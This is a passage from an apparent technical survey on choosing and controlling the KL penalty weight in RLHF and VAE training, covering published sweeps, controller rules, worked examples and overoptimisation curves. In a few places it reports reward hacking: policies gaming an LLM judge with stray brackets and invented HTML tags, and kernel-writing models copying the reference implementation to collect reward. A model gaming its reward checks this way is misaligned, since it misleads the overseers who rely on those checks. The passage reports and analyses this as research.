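Some variants of GRPO leave out this division. The right β then depends on the scale of the raw reward, including any points for formatting, so a β tuned with the division may be several times too large or too small without it, and vice versa.

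### What published sweeps found

The best-known sweep of penalty weights comes from InstructGPT, OpenAI's model for following instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained models with different weights and had labellers rate the outputs. Weights of 0 and 2 both gave poor ratings, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. They used 0.02 for their main models. The poorly rated weight of 2 is a hundred times larger, which fits a broad optimum, at least above the chosen weight.

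A real run can also be far from the Gaussian estimate. For a reward with σ = 1 and β = 0.02, the formula would give a KL of 1,250 nats and a mean reward 50 standard deviations above the reference policy's. A real reward model is unlikely to give any response a score that far above the average. At such low weights, the final KL probably depends more on the length of training and the limits of the reward than on the formula.

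Ouyang and colleagues ran a second sweep to test whether a stronger penalty would stop RLHF from lowering their models' scores on public language benchmarks, including the reading-comprehension tests SQuAD and DROP. They used a policy with 1.3 billion parameters, measured the KL from the original pretrained GPT model, and raised β as high as 2.0. The drops in benchmark scores remained, and the reward fell sharply. Mixing pretraining text into the updates fixed the drops on this model when that text had a weight of at least 20, and a weight of 27.8 worked at every model size.

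A likely reason is that the penalty compares the two models only on the prompts used in RL and the policy's own responses to them. It does not directly limit how the model behaves on a reading-comprehension test that never appears in training. A low KL in the training log is therefore weak evidence that the model has kept its other abilities.

Sweeps can also fail before the choice of β has much effect. In *SuperHF*, Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models based on LLaMA-7B, an open language model, in hyperparameter sweeps totalling 100 runs. Of the runs that used RLHF with PPO, 37% diverged with exploding losses and only 15% increased the reward. Their alternative method samples 16 responses, keeps the one with the highest reward, and trains on it as ordinary text, with a KL penalty towards the original model. This method increased the reward in 85% of runs.

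Both methods had a KL term, so these failures are better evidence about PPO as an optimiser than about the objective. RLHF did not improve the reward when it started from the plain LLaMA model, but it did when it started from a version already trained to follow instructions. Mukobi and colleagues found that starting from this version made optimisation easier over a wide range of KL weights. If most runs in a sweep diverge, it makes sense to adjust the learning rate or the starting model before drawing conclusions about β.

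More recent sweeps use larger weights. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) tests values from 0.03 to 0.15 on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. The reward models were trained on preference labels from GPT-4.1-Nano, which also judged the final outputs against reference answers.

| Qwen 2.5 model size | Before RL | RL, no penalty | RL, tuned KL penalty |
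|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |

The figures are the share of comparisons each model won. All the RL runs used early stopping, which already limits overoptimisation, yet the penalty still raised that share by 4 to 9 percentage points. In both this sweep and InstructGPT's, which used learned reward models, a weight above zero worked better than zero.

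### Why runs with the same weight end at different KLs

Ziegler and colleagues saw different KLs across seeds at the same β. This is consistent with each β having exactly one optimal policy, as described in the previous section, because a run reaches that policy only if training fully converges. Progress can be slow near the optimum, where further changes to the policy improve the objective very little.

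The Gaussian example shows how flat the objective is near its peak. On the frontier the mean reward is σ·√(2·KL), so with σ = 1 and β = 0.224 the objective is √(2·KL) − 0.224·KL. It peaks at 2.236 at 10 nats, and is 2.211 at 8 nats and 2.216 at 12 nats. Two runs could therefore differ by 4 nats and both be within about 1% of the maximum.

Ziegler and colleagues also found that after 2 million sampled continuations, the length of their main runs, their small model earned clearly less reward than the estimated optimum at the same KL. Training for longer closed most of the gap, so the model had not finished training at that point. If a run stops early, its KL depends on how fast the policy moved, which can vary with the seed.

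For their summarisation tasks, Ziegler and colleagues also retrained the reward model on newly collected labels 19 times during RL. Two such runs have different reward models, so their optimal policies differ even at the same β.

The rest of the pipeline can add even more variation. Ackermann and colleagues repeated their whole AlpacaFarm procedure three times for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, including the initial fine-tuning, the reward model and the search for the best β. The KL-penalised models won 25.1%, 27.6% and 38.5% of comparisons. That spread is larger than the gain from the penalty in the table above, so a single run at each weight cannot reliably rank neighbouring weights. Repeating runs at the most promising weights helps, as does recording the KL that each run reached alongside its β.

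### Training without a penalty

A verifiable reward doesn't use a learned reward model, so training can't push responses outside the range where such a model scores reliably. The policy may also need to change a lot to solve harder problems, and a penalty slows that change. Setting β to zero saves computing time too, because training doesn't have to run every response through the reference model.

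Developers of open models differ on whether to use a KL penalty. According to Ackermann and colleagues, recent training with verifiable rewards has generally dropped it, as with GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 in 2025, but the developers of Kimi K2 kept it that year to stabilise training.

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) tested the stability argument on a programming task in *Kevin*. They trained QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, to write CUDA kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors. A correct kernel earned 0.3 plus its speed relative to a standard implementation, and an incorrect one earned nothing. They set β to zero so the model could move freely from its starting point.

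Long runs eventually produced repetitive nonsense. Before training, the model began every chain of reasoning with "Okay,". Around step 48, a growing share began with odd variants such as "Okay Amigos", and the nonsense followed about 15 steps later. Baronio and colleagues tried to prevent this with KL weights of 0.001 and 0.01, but these slowed learning without making training more stable. Dividing the loss by a constant instead of by each response's length and limiting the gradient norm to 0.05 together delayed the nonsense until about step 100.

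This experiment tried only two small weights on one task, so a larger weight might still have helped. But it does show that instability is a poor reason to add a penalty before checking the loss and the gradients. A plateau in the reward also isn't a sign that the penalty is too large. In an earlier version of the training, where the model had only one attempt at each kernel, the reward stopped rising after 50 steps even though β was zero.

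*Target Policy Optimization* (Kaddour, 2026) contains the strongest apparent evidence against dropping the penalty. Small transformers learned from scratch to output transformed copies of short sequences and earned a reward only if the whole output was correct. The table gives the percentage of sequences with at least one mistake after training with GRPO.

| Sequence length | KL weight 0.04 | No KL penalty |
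|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14.5% | 66.6% |
| 8 | 27.6% | 92.5% |
| 9 | 30.0% | over 95% |
| 10 | 50.4% | over 95% |

However, Kaddour's penalty measured the KL from the policy that sampled the current batch, since a model trained from scratch has no separate reference policy. Like PPO's clipping, it discouraged large policy changes, which mattered because the runs made several passes of gradient updates over each batch.

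A further experiment by Kaddour supports this explanation. Early in training, about 90% of prompts had no correct response among their 32 samples. When Kaddour excluded every prompt whose samples all had the same reward, the error rose from 6.3% to 29.7%. During the later passes over a batch, the penalty on those prompts had been pulling the policy back towards the one that sampled the batch.

This kind of penalty has no gradient at the first update on a fresh batch, because the two policies are then identical, so it would have no effect on a run that makes only one update per batch. Kaddour's results are a reason to be careful about reusing batches without enough control over the size of each step, but they are not evidence about whether a language model needs a penalty towards its original reference policy.

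### A rule and a judge on the same problems

Ackermann and colleagues compared two kinds of reward on the same task, with and without a KL penalty towards the reference model. They trained Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, which contains school-level maths word problems. One reward came from a rule that checked the final answer. The other came from a judge, a separate 1.5-billion-parameter language model that saw the problem, the correct answer and the trained model's response, and scored correctness from 1 to 5. Accuracy on held-out problems was as follows:

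| Training | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.05 | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The sharpest contrast is between the smaller model with a rule, which the penalty hurt, and the larger model with a judge, which collapsed without it. Those cases differ in both model size and reward, so it is safer to compare models of the same size. For the larger model, the penalty made almost no difference with the rule but raised the score by 54 points with the judge. For the smaller model, it lowered the score by 8 points with the rule and raised it by 3.5 with the judge, although that gain is about the size of the variation between seeds. The larger model had only one run per setting, but a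 54-point difference is hard to attribute to chance.

Without a penalty, the policy learned to exploit the judge. In the 0.5-billion-parameter runs, the judge's scores rose steeply while true accuracy peaked early, and the responses filled up with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. This happened even though the judge was given the correct answer throughout, so having the answer does not make a judge reliable on text from a policy trained to raise its scores.

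The 8-point drop with the rule was measured at a β of 0.05, which Ackermann and colleagues took from their RLHF experiments and did not tune for this task. As β approaches zero, a penalised run becomes the same as an unpenalised one, so a small enough weight would presumably have come close to 52.1%. The result shows that 0.05 was too high for this model and training length, but not whether a smaller penalty would do any harm.

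The penalty must have lowered accuracy either by slowing training or because the network could improve only through changes that raised the KL far more than the optimal policy needs. The optimum itself cannot easily explain the lower accuracy. A correct answer earned 2 points, so at β = 0.05 the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer over a wrong one by e^40, other things being equal, and would correctly answer nearly every problem that the reference ever gets right. Jia and colleagues' runs in the previous section had a similar gap between the optimum and the result.

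Even the rule-based reward gave up to 3 points for formatting, compared with 2 for a correct answer, and the 0.5-billion-parameter model trained without a penalty focused too much on format. Ackermann and colleagues reduced this with gradient regularisation, which penalises large gradients of the expected reward and so favours policies whose reward changes little when the parameters change slightly. This method beat both alternatives in every column without limiting the distance from the reference.

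In a second experiment, a rule still produced uneven progress. On MATH, a harder set of problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained without a penalty increased its accuracy on the hardest group of questions from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. Its accuracy on the easiest group kept rising, from 87.0% to 87.9%. Overall accuracy ended at 54.8%, compared with 57.6% under gradient regularisation. The experiment did not include a KL penalty on MATH, so it doesn't show that one would have helped.

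### How the quality of the reward decides

A KL penalty is worth using when training can reach responses that score well but are bad, as it could with both the reward model and the judge. With an accurate rule, a policy that scores better is better at the task, so the penalty mostly limits improvement. A sensible default is therefore to start with a weight of zero for an accurate rule and a tuned positive weight for a learned reward model or a judge.

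A reward being verifiable doesn't settle which case applies. In Baronio and colleagues' early experiments, smaller models earned rewards by copying the standard implementation they were supposed to replace, or by falling back on it when their own kernel failed. The automatic check didn't test whether the models had actually replaced it. Baronio and colleagues responded by using a stronger starting model and stricter rules, which gave no reward to any response that used the standard library's operations. A KL penalty might have slowed the cheating, but cheating would still have earned a higher reward than a genuine attempt that failed.

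Repairing the reward, where possible, is usually better than restraining the policy. With the same penalty, the 1.5-billion-parameter model finished 17 points lower when trained with the judge than with the rule. Keeping the policy close to its reference limited the damage from the judge's errors, but it could not supply the information that a correct check would have given.

Some rewards fall between a rule and a judge, such as unit tests that cover only part of a program's behaviour. For these, one can include β = 0 in the sweep and score every run with a better check that training never uses, such as additional tests or a sample of human reviews. If the training reward and the better check rise together at β = 0, there is little over-optimisation for the penalty to prevent. If the better check stalls or falls while the training reward rises, the weight should be chosen using the better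 check, because the training reward will nearly always be highest at the smallest weight.

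## Holding the divergence at a target with a controller

A KL controller adjusts β during training to keep the KL near a target the user chooses. After each batch, it raises β if the measured KL is above the target and lowers β if it is below.

VAEs need a controller like this because no constant β reliably produces a given rate. In RLHF, a constant β would determine the KL of a fully converged run, so a controller is mainly useful when runs stop before convergence or the scale of the reward is unknown.

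In the rules below, T is the target, KL is the measured value, and e = KL − T is the error. When the error is positive, β should increase.

### Four rules from VAE training

Soft free bits changes β in steps of fixed size. Pelsmaeker and Aziz tuned it on the Penn Treebank and chose a target of 6.46 nats, a step of 0.01 and a dead band reaching 5% above the target. β rises by 0.01 when the KL exceeds 6.78 nats, falls by 0.01 when the KL is below 6.46, and stays the same in between. β must stay between 0 and 1, so crossing the whole range takes about 100 updates.

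Pelsmaeker and Aziz also propose a method of their own, minimum desired rate, which maximises the ELBO on the condition that the rate is at least T. A Lagrange multiplier u, which cannot be negative, turns the condition into an extra term:

L = ELBO + u·(KL − T)

Training maximises L over the network's weights and minimises it over u. The ELBO already contains −KL, so the total weight on the KL penalty is β = 1 − u. The derivative of L with respect to u is KL − T, so a gradient descent step with learning rate ρ is

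u ← u − ρ·(KL − T), which means β ← β + ρ·(KL − T)

A KL below the target therefore lowers β. The update printed in the paper has the opposite sign, u + ρ·(KL − T). Starting from a KL of zero, that update would keep u at its lower limit of zero and β at 1. This is equivalent to the plain VAE, which collapsed in the same experiments. The reported runs reached their targets, so the code presumably used the correct sign.

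The same derivation works for RLHF. Maximising the expected reward subject to KL ≤ T gives the objective E[r] − β·(KL − T), where β is now the multiplier, and its update is again β ← β + ρ·(KL − T). The VAE version differs in that u can exceed 1, which makes β negative, so each extra nat of KL from the encoder raises the objective.

A third approach does not track past errors. In *On the Importance of the Kullback-Leibler Divergence Term in Variational Autoencoders*, Prokhorov, Shareghi and colleagues (2019) replace the KL term with β·|KL − T| and keep β at 1. Alemi and colleagues used the same kind of loss on their toy data. Above the target, the gradient is that of an ordinary KL penalty. Below it, the gradient's sign flips, so the objective rewards divergence.

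This penalty holds the KL at T only if β is larger than the reduction in distortion from one more nat of rate. Otherwise the encoder can lower its total loss by exceeding the target, despite the penalty. The results of Prokhorov and colleagues suggest why a β of 1 was enough. On three text collections, raising the rate from 3 to 15 nats reduced distortion by 0.75 to 0.92 nats per added nat of rate, and raising it from 15 to about 100 reduced distortion by 0.25 to 0.62 nats per added nat.

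The fourth rule comes from control engineering. In *ControlVAE*, Shao, Yao and colleagues (2020) use a proportional-integral (PI) controller, which adds a response to the current error and a response to the sum of all errors so far. With the error written as KL − T, their rule is

β = K_p/(1 + exp(−e)) + K_i·(sum of errors) + β_min

For text, they set K_p to 0.01, K_i to 0.0001 and β_min to 0, and kept β between 0 and 1. The first term can't exceed 0.01, so when β is large, nearly all of it comes from the sum. If the KL stays 5 nats above the target, the sum grows by 0.0005 per step, and β takes about 2,000 steps to go from 0 to 1.

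### The rules used for language models

Ziegler and colleagues measure the error relative to the target and clip it:

error = (KL − T)/T, clipped to between −0.2 and 0.2

β ← β·(1 + 0.1·error)

They describe this as a proportional controller in log space. A proportional controller sets its output from the current error alone, however, while this rule multiplies the previous β by a new factor every time. Taking logarithms shows the effect of n updates:

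log β after n updates ≈ log β at the start + 0.1·(sum of the n errors)

The rule is therefore an integral controller acting on log β. A proportional controller with the same gain and clipping could never move β more than 2% from its starting value. Because the rule sums the errors, β can move as far as necessary, and it settles only when the KL is at the target. However, a sum that has built up in one direction takes time to reverse.

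Two papers from 2026 use variations on this rule. *FSPO* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes a baseline that replaces the factor with an exponential and does not clip the error. *Pixelis* (Zhou, 2026) trains a vision-language model with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) rule, which also responds to the change in the error since the last update.

| Rule | New value of β | Limits on β |
|---|---|---|
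| Soft free bits | β ± 0.01 outside a band around T | 0 to 1 |
| Minimum desired rate | β + ρ·e | at most 1 |
| Absolute difference | 1 above T, −1 below T | none needed |
| ControlVAE, for text | 0.01/(1 + exp(−e)) + 0.0001·(sum of e) | 0 to 1 |
| Ziegler and colleagues | β·(1 + 0.1·clipped e/T) | none in the formula |
| Hu and colleagues | β·exp(0.15·e/T) | 0.03 to 0.35 |
| Zhou | β·(1 + 0.30·e + 0.05·(sum of e) + 0.10·(change in e)) | 0.001 to 100 |

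As before, the labels in the PID rule shift because each update multiplies β, so the terms accumulate in log β. The term labelled proportional therefore acts as an integral, and the term labelled integral acts as a double integral. The derivative term acts as the proportional term, because the changes in the error add up to the current error.

### A run worked by hand

An RLHF run starts at a KL of zero, which is 100% below any target. This error is clipped to −0.2, so Ziegler and colleagues' rule lowers β by 2% at every update. β halves in about 35 updates and falls to 13% of its starting value after 100. It keeps falling at this rate until the KL is within 20% of the target (4.8 nats for a target of 6). If the KL then rises above 7.2 nats, β grows by 2% per update and takes about 102 updates to return from 13% to its starting value.

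A run of 2 million responses in batches of 1,024, the size Ziegler and colleagues used for their style tasks, has about 1,950 updates. Changing β by a factor of ten takes about 115 updates, so there is plenty of time to correct a bad starting value. However, β falls during the first updates even if the starting value was right, because the policy has not had time to move.

As a simple example, take the Gaussian rewards of the previous section with σ = 1, so that a policy with mean reward m has a KL of m²/2 and an objective of m − β·m²/2. Each update moves m by 0.03 times the objective's slope, 1 − βm. The KL target is 6 nats, and β starts at about 0.29, the weight at which the optimal policy has a KL of 6 nats.

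| Update | β | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.11 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 3.5 |
| 130 | 0.02 | 6 |
| 200 | 0.09 | 13 |
| 240 | 0.19 | 15 |
| 300 | 0.62 | 8 |
| 350 | 0.39 | 3.6 |

When the KL first reaches its target, β is a twelfth of the correct value, and the KL rises to two and a half times the target. By the time the KL comes back down, β is more than twice the correct value, so the KL falls well below 6 nats. With a constant β of 0.29, the same model reaches 4.6 nats at update 240 and never exceeds 6.

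Once the swings are small, they halve about every 160 updates. A run of 1,950 updates would settle, but a run of 300 would end mid-swing, so its final KL would mean little. The swings would last longer if the policy responded more slowly relative to the controller, and a policy that responded within a few updates would hardly overshoot.

Overshoot is more dangerous in RLHF than in a VAE. A VAE that briefly exceeds its target rate has put too much information in z, and a larger β can remove it. A policy that spends a hundred updates at twice its intended KL may find a flaw in the reward model. Exploiting that flaw still raises the reward at any later KL, so bringing the KL back to the target may not remove the exploit.

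### Limits, derivative terms and smoothing

The simplest protection is a lower limit on β. In the small model, a floor of half the correct weight, about 0.145, reduces the peak from 15 nats to about 7.5. Setting this floor requires a rough estimate of the correct weight, which the spread of rewards within each prompt can provide. The floor also limits how far β can fall when the KL stays low for an unrelated reason, such as a reward that gives no signal yet.

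A floor or ceiling on β also limits which targets the controller can reach. In a longer paper also titled *ControlVAE*, Shao, Xiao and colleagues (2020) advise choosing a target between the KL that training reaches at the highest permitted β and the KL it reaches at the lowest. If β is capped at 1, for example, the controller cannot push a VAE's KL below the plain VAE's.

If a controller stores its sum of errors separately from β, the sum can keep growing after β has hit a limit, which engineers call windup. Suppose ControlVAE has a target of 3 nats and the KL stays at zero for 5,000 steps. The sum then contributes −1.5 to β, and the KL would have to stay 5 nats above the target for about 3,000 steps before β could rise above zero.

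The usual remedy is to stop adding to the sum while β is out of range. As printed, Shao and colleagues' algorithm tests whether the previous β was within its limits, but it has already clipped that β, so the test can fail only at the first step. An implementation should test the unclipped value instead. Ziegler and colleagues' rule avoids the problem because β itself stores the accumulated error, so limiting β limits both.

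A derivative term reduces overshoot by reacting to how fast the KL is changing. When the KL is rising quickly, the term pushes β up even if the KL is still below the target. In the small model, adding the change in relative error with a gain of 1 makes small swings die out three times as fast.

The derivative term is sensitive to noise, which is why Shao and colleagues leave it out. For two Gaussians with equal spread and a KL of 6 nats, the standard k1 estimate over 1,024 responses has a standard error of about 0.11 nats, or 1.8% of the target. This noise hardly affects a rule that responds to the gap between the measured KL and its target. But the difference between two successive estimates has a standard error of 0.15 nats, which can be larger than the true change in a single update. With 64 responses per batch, the standard error of that difference is 0.61 nats.

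Zhou keeps the derivative term but smooths the measured KL first, giving each new measurement a weight of 0.1 and the running average a weight of 0.9. If the errors are independent, this cuts the noise to about a quarter but adds a delay of roughly nine updates. Zhou also turns the derivative term off for the first 100 steps, when the KL changes fastest.

The accumulated sum in this PID rule needs just as much care. At a KL of zero and a target of 0.15, the 0.30 term lowers β by 4.5% per update. The 0.05 term adds another 0.75 percentage points with each further update, until the sum reaches its limit of −5 after about 33 updates. If the KL is still zero then, β falls by almost 30% per update, compared with 2% under the rule of Ziegler and colleagues.

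### How closely runs meet their targets

VAE controllers keep the KL close to its target. Prokhorov and colleagues trained text VAEs with three kinds of decoder and targets from 3 to 100 nats, and the KL stayed within 1 nat of the target in every experiment. An error of 1 nat is a third of the smallest target but only 1% of the largest.

Pelsmaeker and Aziz reached an average rate of 5.0 nats using minimum desired rate with a target of 5, and 6.4 nats using soft free bits with a target of 6.46. The standard deviation across five runs was at most 0.2 nats. When they varied the target from 5 to 50 nats, minimum desired rate reached high targets earlier in training than ordinary free bits did, and its rate on held-out text ended closer to the target.

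Shao and colleagues tested ControlVAE on the Penn Treebank with a Transformer decoder, which is powerful enough to make collapse likely. The controller held the KL steady at targets of 1.5 and 3 nats. The KL still vanished under warm-up schedules that reached full weight after 20,000 or 50,000 steps.

Ziegler and colleagues set targets of 6 and 10 nats, and one of 8 nats for a smaller model that they trained with five random seeds. Over 24 tokens, these targets equal 0.25 to 0.42 nats per token.

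The closest measurement for a recent language model comes from Zhou, who trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images and videos by calling tools such as cropping and text recognition. The controller's target was 0.15 nats per token, with a permitted range of 0.10 to 0.20. While the model kept learning from unlabelled test questions, the median divergence was about 0.16 and the 95th percentile about 0.19.

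The reference in that phase was a moving average of the model's weights, lagging the model by about 100 updates. The controller therefore limited how fast the model changed, but the model could still move further from its starting point for as long as training continued. In an earlier phase, Zhou used the same controller with a frozen reference, which is closer to ordinary RLHF.

The KL did not always stay inside the corridor. On a set of 5,000 shifted questions, Zhou flipped 30% of the votes that supplied the training signal. When the system accepted a simple majority, the 95th percentile of the KL rose to 0.31. Weighting the votes by confidence and skipping uncertain questions lowered it to 0.21, still slightly outside the corridor. A controller reacts only after the KL has moved, so a bad enough training signal can push the policy out faster than β can respond.

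### Reversed signs, wrong units and unreachable targets

A controller with its sign reversed pushes the KL away from the target. If the rule of Ziegler and colleagues relaxed the penalty when the KL was too high and tightened it when the KL was too low, β would rise by 2% per update at the start of a run. It would double every 35 updates and reach a thousand times its starting value after 350, so the policy would stay near the reference. If the KL somehow got above the target, β would fall and the KL would keep rising.

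The sign of the β update is sometimes wrong in written descriptions and printed formulas, as in the minimum desired rate update. Plotting β and the KL together is a quick check. β should rise whenever the measured KL is above the target. If β grows steadily while the KL is near zero, or shrinks while the KL is far above the target, the sign is probably reversed.

A mismatch in units can effectively remove the penalty. If the target is 6 nats per response but the code averages the KL over tokens, a 500-token response would need a total KL of 3,000 nats to reach it. The controller therefore lowers β towards zero, even though the target in the configuration file looks sensible.

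Copying a target from one library to another is an easy way to make this mistake, because libraries can measure the divergence differently. The original PPO trainer in Hugging Face's TRL library, available until late 2024, started with β = 0.2 and a target of 6 nats summed over the response. The verl library's 2025 versions used a constant β by default, and their optional controller had a default target of 0.1 nats averaged over tokens.

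TRL's trainer also replaced the gain of 0.1 with the batch size divided by a "horizon", which defaults to 10,000 responses. With a batch of 1,024, the gain is close to that of Ziegler and colleagues. With the default batch of 128, it is 0.0128, so β changes by at most 0.26% per update and takes at least about 270 updates to halve. On a short run, β therefore stays nearly constant.

A target can also be out of reach because diverging that far brings no additional reward. With a binary reward and a reference policy that succeeds 10% of the time, the optimal policy's KL never exceeds 2.3 nats, however small β is. A controller with a target of 6 nats would keep lowering β indefinitely, which effectively removes the penalty.

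A related failure occurs when the penalty has no average effect on the policy, as with the k1 estimate in the loss. Once the KL passed the target, the controller would raise β without limit. The rising β would not bring the KL down, but it would add more and more noise to the gradient.

Of the VAE rules, the absolute-difference penalty transfers worst to RLHF. In a VAE, extra KL can carry information about the data that the decoder can use. In RLHF, while the divergence is below the target, the objective would reward the policy by β for each nat it adds, and the policy can add divergence as easily with odd wording as with better answers. A controller that keeps β at zero or above avoids this because it can remove the penalty on divergence but can't reward it.

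### Better results, or only comparable ones

The VAE evidence suggests that the benefit comes from the KL level itself, and that a well-chosen constant weight provides most of that benefit. Pelsmaeker and Aziz chose each method's settings by searching over 25 full training runs. The table shows perplexity, a measure of prediction error per token (lower is better), on the Penn Treebank.

| Method | Rate in nats | Perplexity |
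|---|---|---|
| Plain VAE | 0.0 | 105.7 |
| Constant β = 0.66 | 5.3 | 101.7 |
| Minimum desired rate, target 5 | 5.0 | 102.1 |
| Soft free bits, target 6.46 | 6.4 | 101.0 |

Each perplexity has a standard deviation of about 0.5 across runs, so the three methods that avoided collapse are hard to tell apart. Pelsmaeker and Aziz still recommend setting a rate directly, because a rate is easier to interpret than a weight and can be chosen by trying a handful of values.

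They also trained on two larger collections, Yahoo and Yelp, where the difference in consistency was clearer. With a constant β of 0.4, the rate averaged 6.3 nats with a standard deviation of 1.7 on Yahoo, and 4.2 with a standard deviation of 0.4 on Yelp. Minimum desired rate gave 5.0 on both, with a standard deviation that rounds to zero. The loss per document improved by only 0.6 nats out of about 329 on Yahoo and 0.7 out of about 358 on Yelp. The constant-β figures came from earlier work with the same set-up, so even these gains may partly reflect differences between implementations.

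An image experiment by Shao and colleagues separates the effect of the controller from that of the target more cleanly. A plain VAE trained on photographs of faces had a KL of about 170 nats. With a target of 170, the controller's β converged to 1 and the reconstruction error matched the plain VAE's. Image quality was also about the same, with a score of 58.75 against the plain VAE's 58.71 (lower is better). Raising the target to 200 improved the score to 55.16. In this experiment, all of the improvement therefore came from allowing more KL, and none from changing β during training.

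Their dialogue results are harder to interpret. ControlVAE had a perplexity of 8.8 at a KL of 35 nats, compared with 16.8 for a warm-up schedule that ended at 17 nats. Because the KLs were so different, we can't tell from this comparison whether a constant weight that also reached 35 nats would have done as well.

For language models, Hu and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of a KL controller with fixed settings. They trained the open model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO to repair malformed structured data, using an automatic check as the reward. Every method had the same limits on tokens, optimiser steps and computing time. Some of their results, averaged over three seeds, are below. Failure is the share of training intervals that broke a stability rule.

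| Control method | Accuracy | Accuracy on a shifted test | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice among three presets | 58.7% | 50.8% | 8.2% |
| Best single preset | 60.1% | 52.4% | 6.1% |
| KL controller | 61.9% | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| Learned controller, initial readings only | 62.8% | 55.0% | 4.3% |
| Fixed formula using current readings | 63.0% | 55.7% | 3.1% |
| FSPO | 66.1% | 59.4% | 1.4% |

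The KL controller beat the best fixed preset by 1.8 points, and by 2.2 on the shifted test. But the comparison favored the controller. The fixed presets covered only KL weights of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.30, each tied to a particular temperature, number of responses per prompt and clipping range. The controller could use any weight from 0.03 to 0.35, and Hu and colleagues chose its gain and target using calibration data. Part of its advantage may come from a better average weight, which a proper sweep of fixed weights would also have found.

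The drop in failures is partly due to how failures are measured, since one of the stability rules is that the KL must not exceed 0.30. Training with a controller that targets a KL of 0.10 should break that rule less often, even if it doesn't produce a better model.

Despite this gain, the KL controller ranked ninth in accuracy among the 12 methods that Hu and colleagues compared. Most of the methods above it also adjusted settings such as temperature and group size. The learned controller in the fourth row of the table adjusted them using only readings from the start of training, and it still scored higher than the KL controller. On this task, KL feedback helped less than control over the other settings.

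Zhou reports a much larger effect. With the controller, accuracy rose from 73.0% to 76.5% over 8,000 updates of test-time learning. Without KL control, the KL rose above 0.40 nats per token and accuracy collapsed. The run therefore needed a penalty, but the comparison does not show that the penalty had to adapt, because it removed KL control instead of fixing β at a suitable constant.

Making runs comparable is a stronger reason to use a controller. The two Gaussian runs from the previous section that ended at 8 and 12 nats scored almost equally well on the training objective, but their mean rewards would be 4.0 and 4.9. Someone comparing two reward models or two optimisers could easily mistake that gap for a real improvement. If a controller kept both runs between 9.5 and 10.5 nats, their rewards would differ by at most 0.2. Ziegler and colleagues built their controller to make runs comparable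 in this way.

A controller can also remove the need for a sweep over constant weights. Shao and colleagues point out that it adjusts the weight within one training run, while a sweep needs many. In RLHF this is most useful when the reward scale is unknown or changes partway through training. If a retrained reward model doubles the spread of its scores, the ideal KL would quadruple with a constant weight, but the rule of Ziegler and colleagues can double β within about 35 updates.

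Once a run has settled, the average β over its last few hundred updates is a good estimate of the constant weight that would give the same KL. Repeating the run with that constant is an easy way to test whether the adjustment itself mattered, and it avoids the early drop in β. The settled value also measures how much the proxy reward would rise with one more nat of KL. If β settles close to its lower limit, more KL would add little proxy reward, and a lower target would sacrifice almost none.

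## Choosing the target, and constraining the reward instead

With a controller, the user chooses a target KL instead of β. VAE researchers can often base that target on the data. In RLHF the best target is the KL at which the gold reward peaks, and finding it takes some measurements of gold reward, because the proxy reward alone doesn't show where the peak is. With the same measurements, the user can instead choose a value for the proxy reward, hold it there and minimise the KL.

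### Where VAE targets come from

Alemi and colleagues could set a rate of 0.5 nats for their toy data because they had built 0.5 nats of information into it. For real data this amount is rarely known, but a VAE user can compare reconstructions with the originals and raise the target until they look good enough. Shao and colleagues advise keeping the target between the KLs reached at the highest and lowest permitted β, because the controller cannot reach targets outside that range.

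With a binary reward, RLHF has a similar guide, since the reference policy's success rate sets an upper limit on the useful KL.

A learned reward model provides no such limit. Proxy reward rises with KL all along the frontier, so choosing the target by proxy reward would always mean choosing a higher one. The attainable range shows which KL values training can reach, but not which of them produce better responses.

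### Gold reward as a function of KL

Gao and colleagues measured the gold reward that a policy reaches at each KL. Their gold reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one with the higher gold score. They trained proxy reward models on these labels, holding back 10% of the pairs for testing. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The KL for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

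Writing d for the square root of the KL, they fitted these curves to the gain in gold reward:

best-of-n: d·(A − B·d)

reinforcement learning: d·(A − B·log d)

A and B are constants fitted separately for each method. A sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and B sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, a KL divergence of 10 nats. The reinforcement learning curve probably fails near zero KL, where its slope is infinite.

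Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = A/(2B) for best-of-n and at log d = A/B − 1 for reinforcement learning. The curves then give the cost of missing the best KL, whatever A and B are:

| KL as a multiple of the best KL | Share of peak gain, reinforcement learning | Share of peak gain, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 85% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 91% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 92% | 83% |
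| 4 | 61% | 0% |

A KL target that is wrong by a factor of two therefore does little harm. Setting it to half the best KL does less harm than setting it to double, so it is safer to guess low.

The best KL depends strongly on the reward model. In reinforcement learning, A was nearly the same for every proxy size, while B fell as the proxy grew. If the peak is at 20 nats, lowering B by 10% moves it to 35 nats and raises the peak gain by 19%. Keeping the target at 20 nats would still achieve 97% of the new peak gain.

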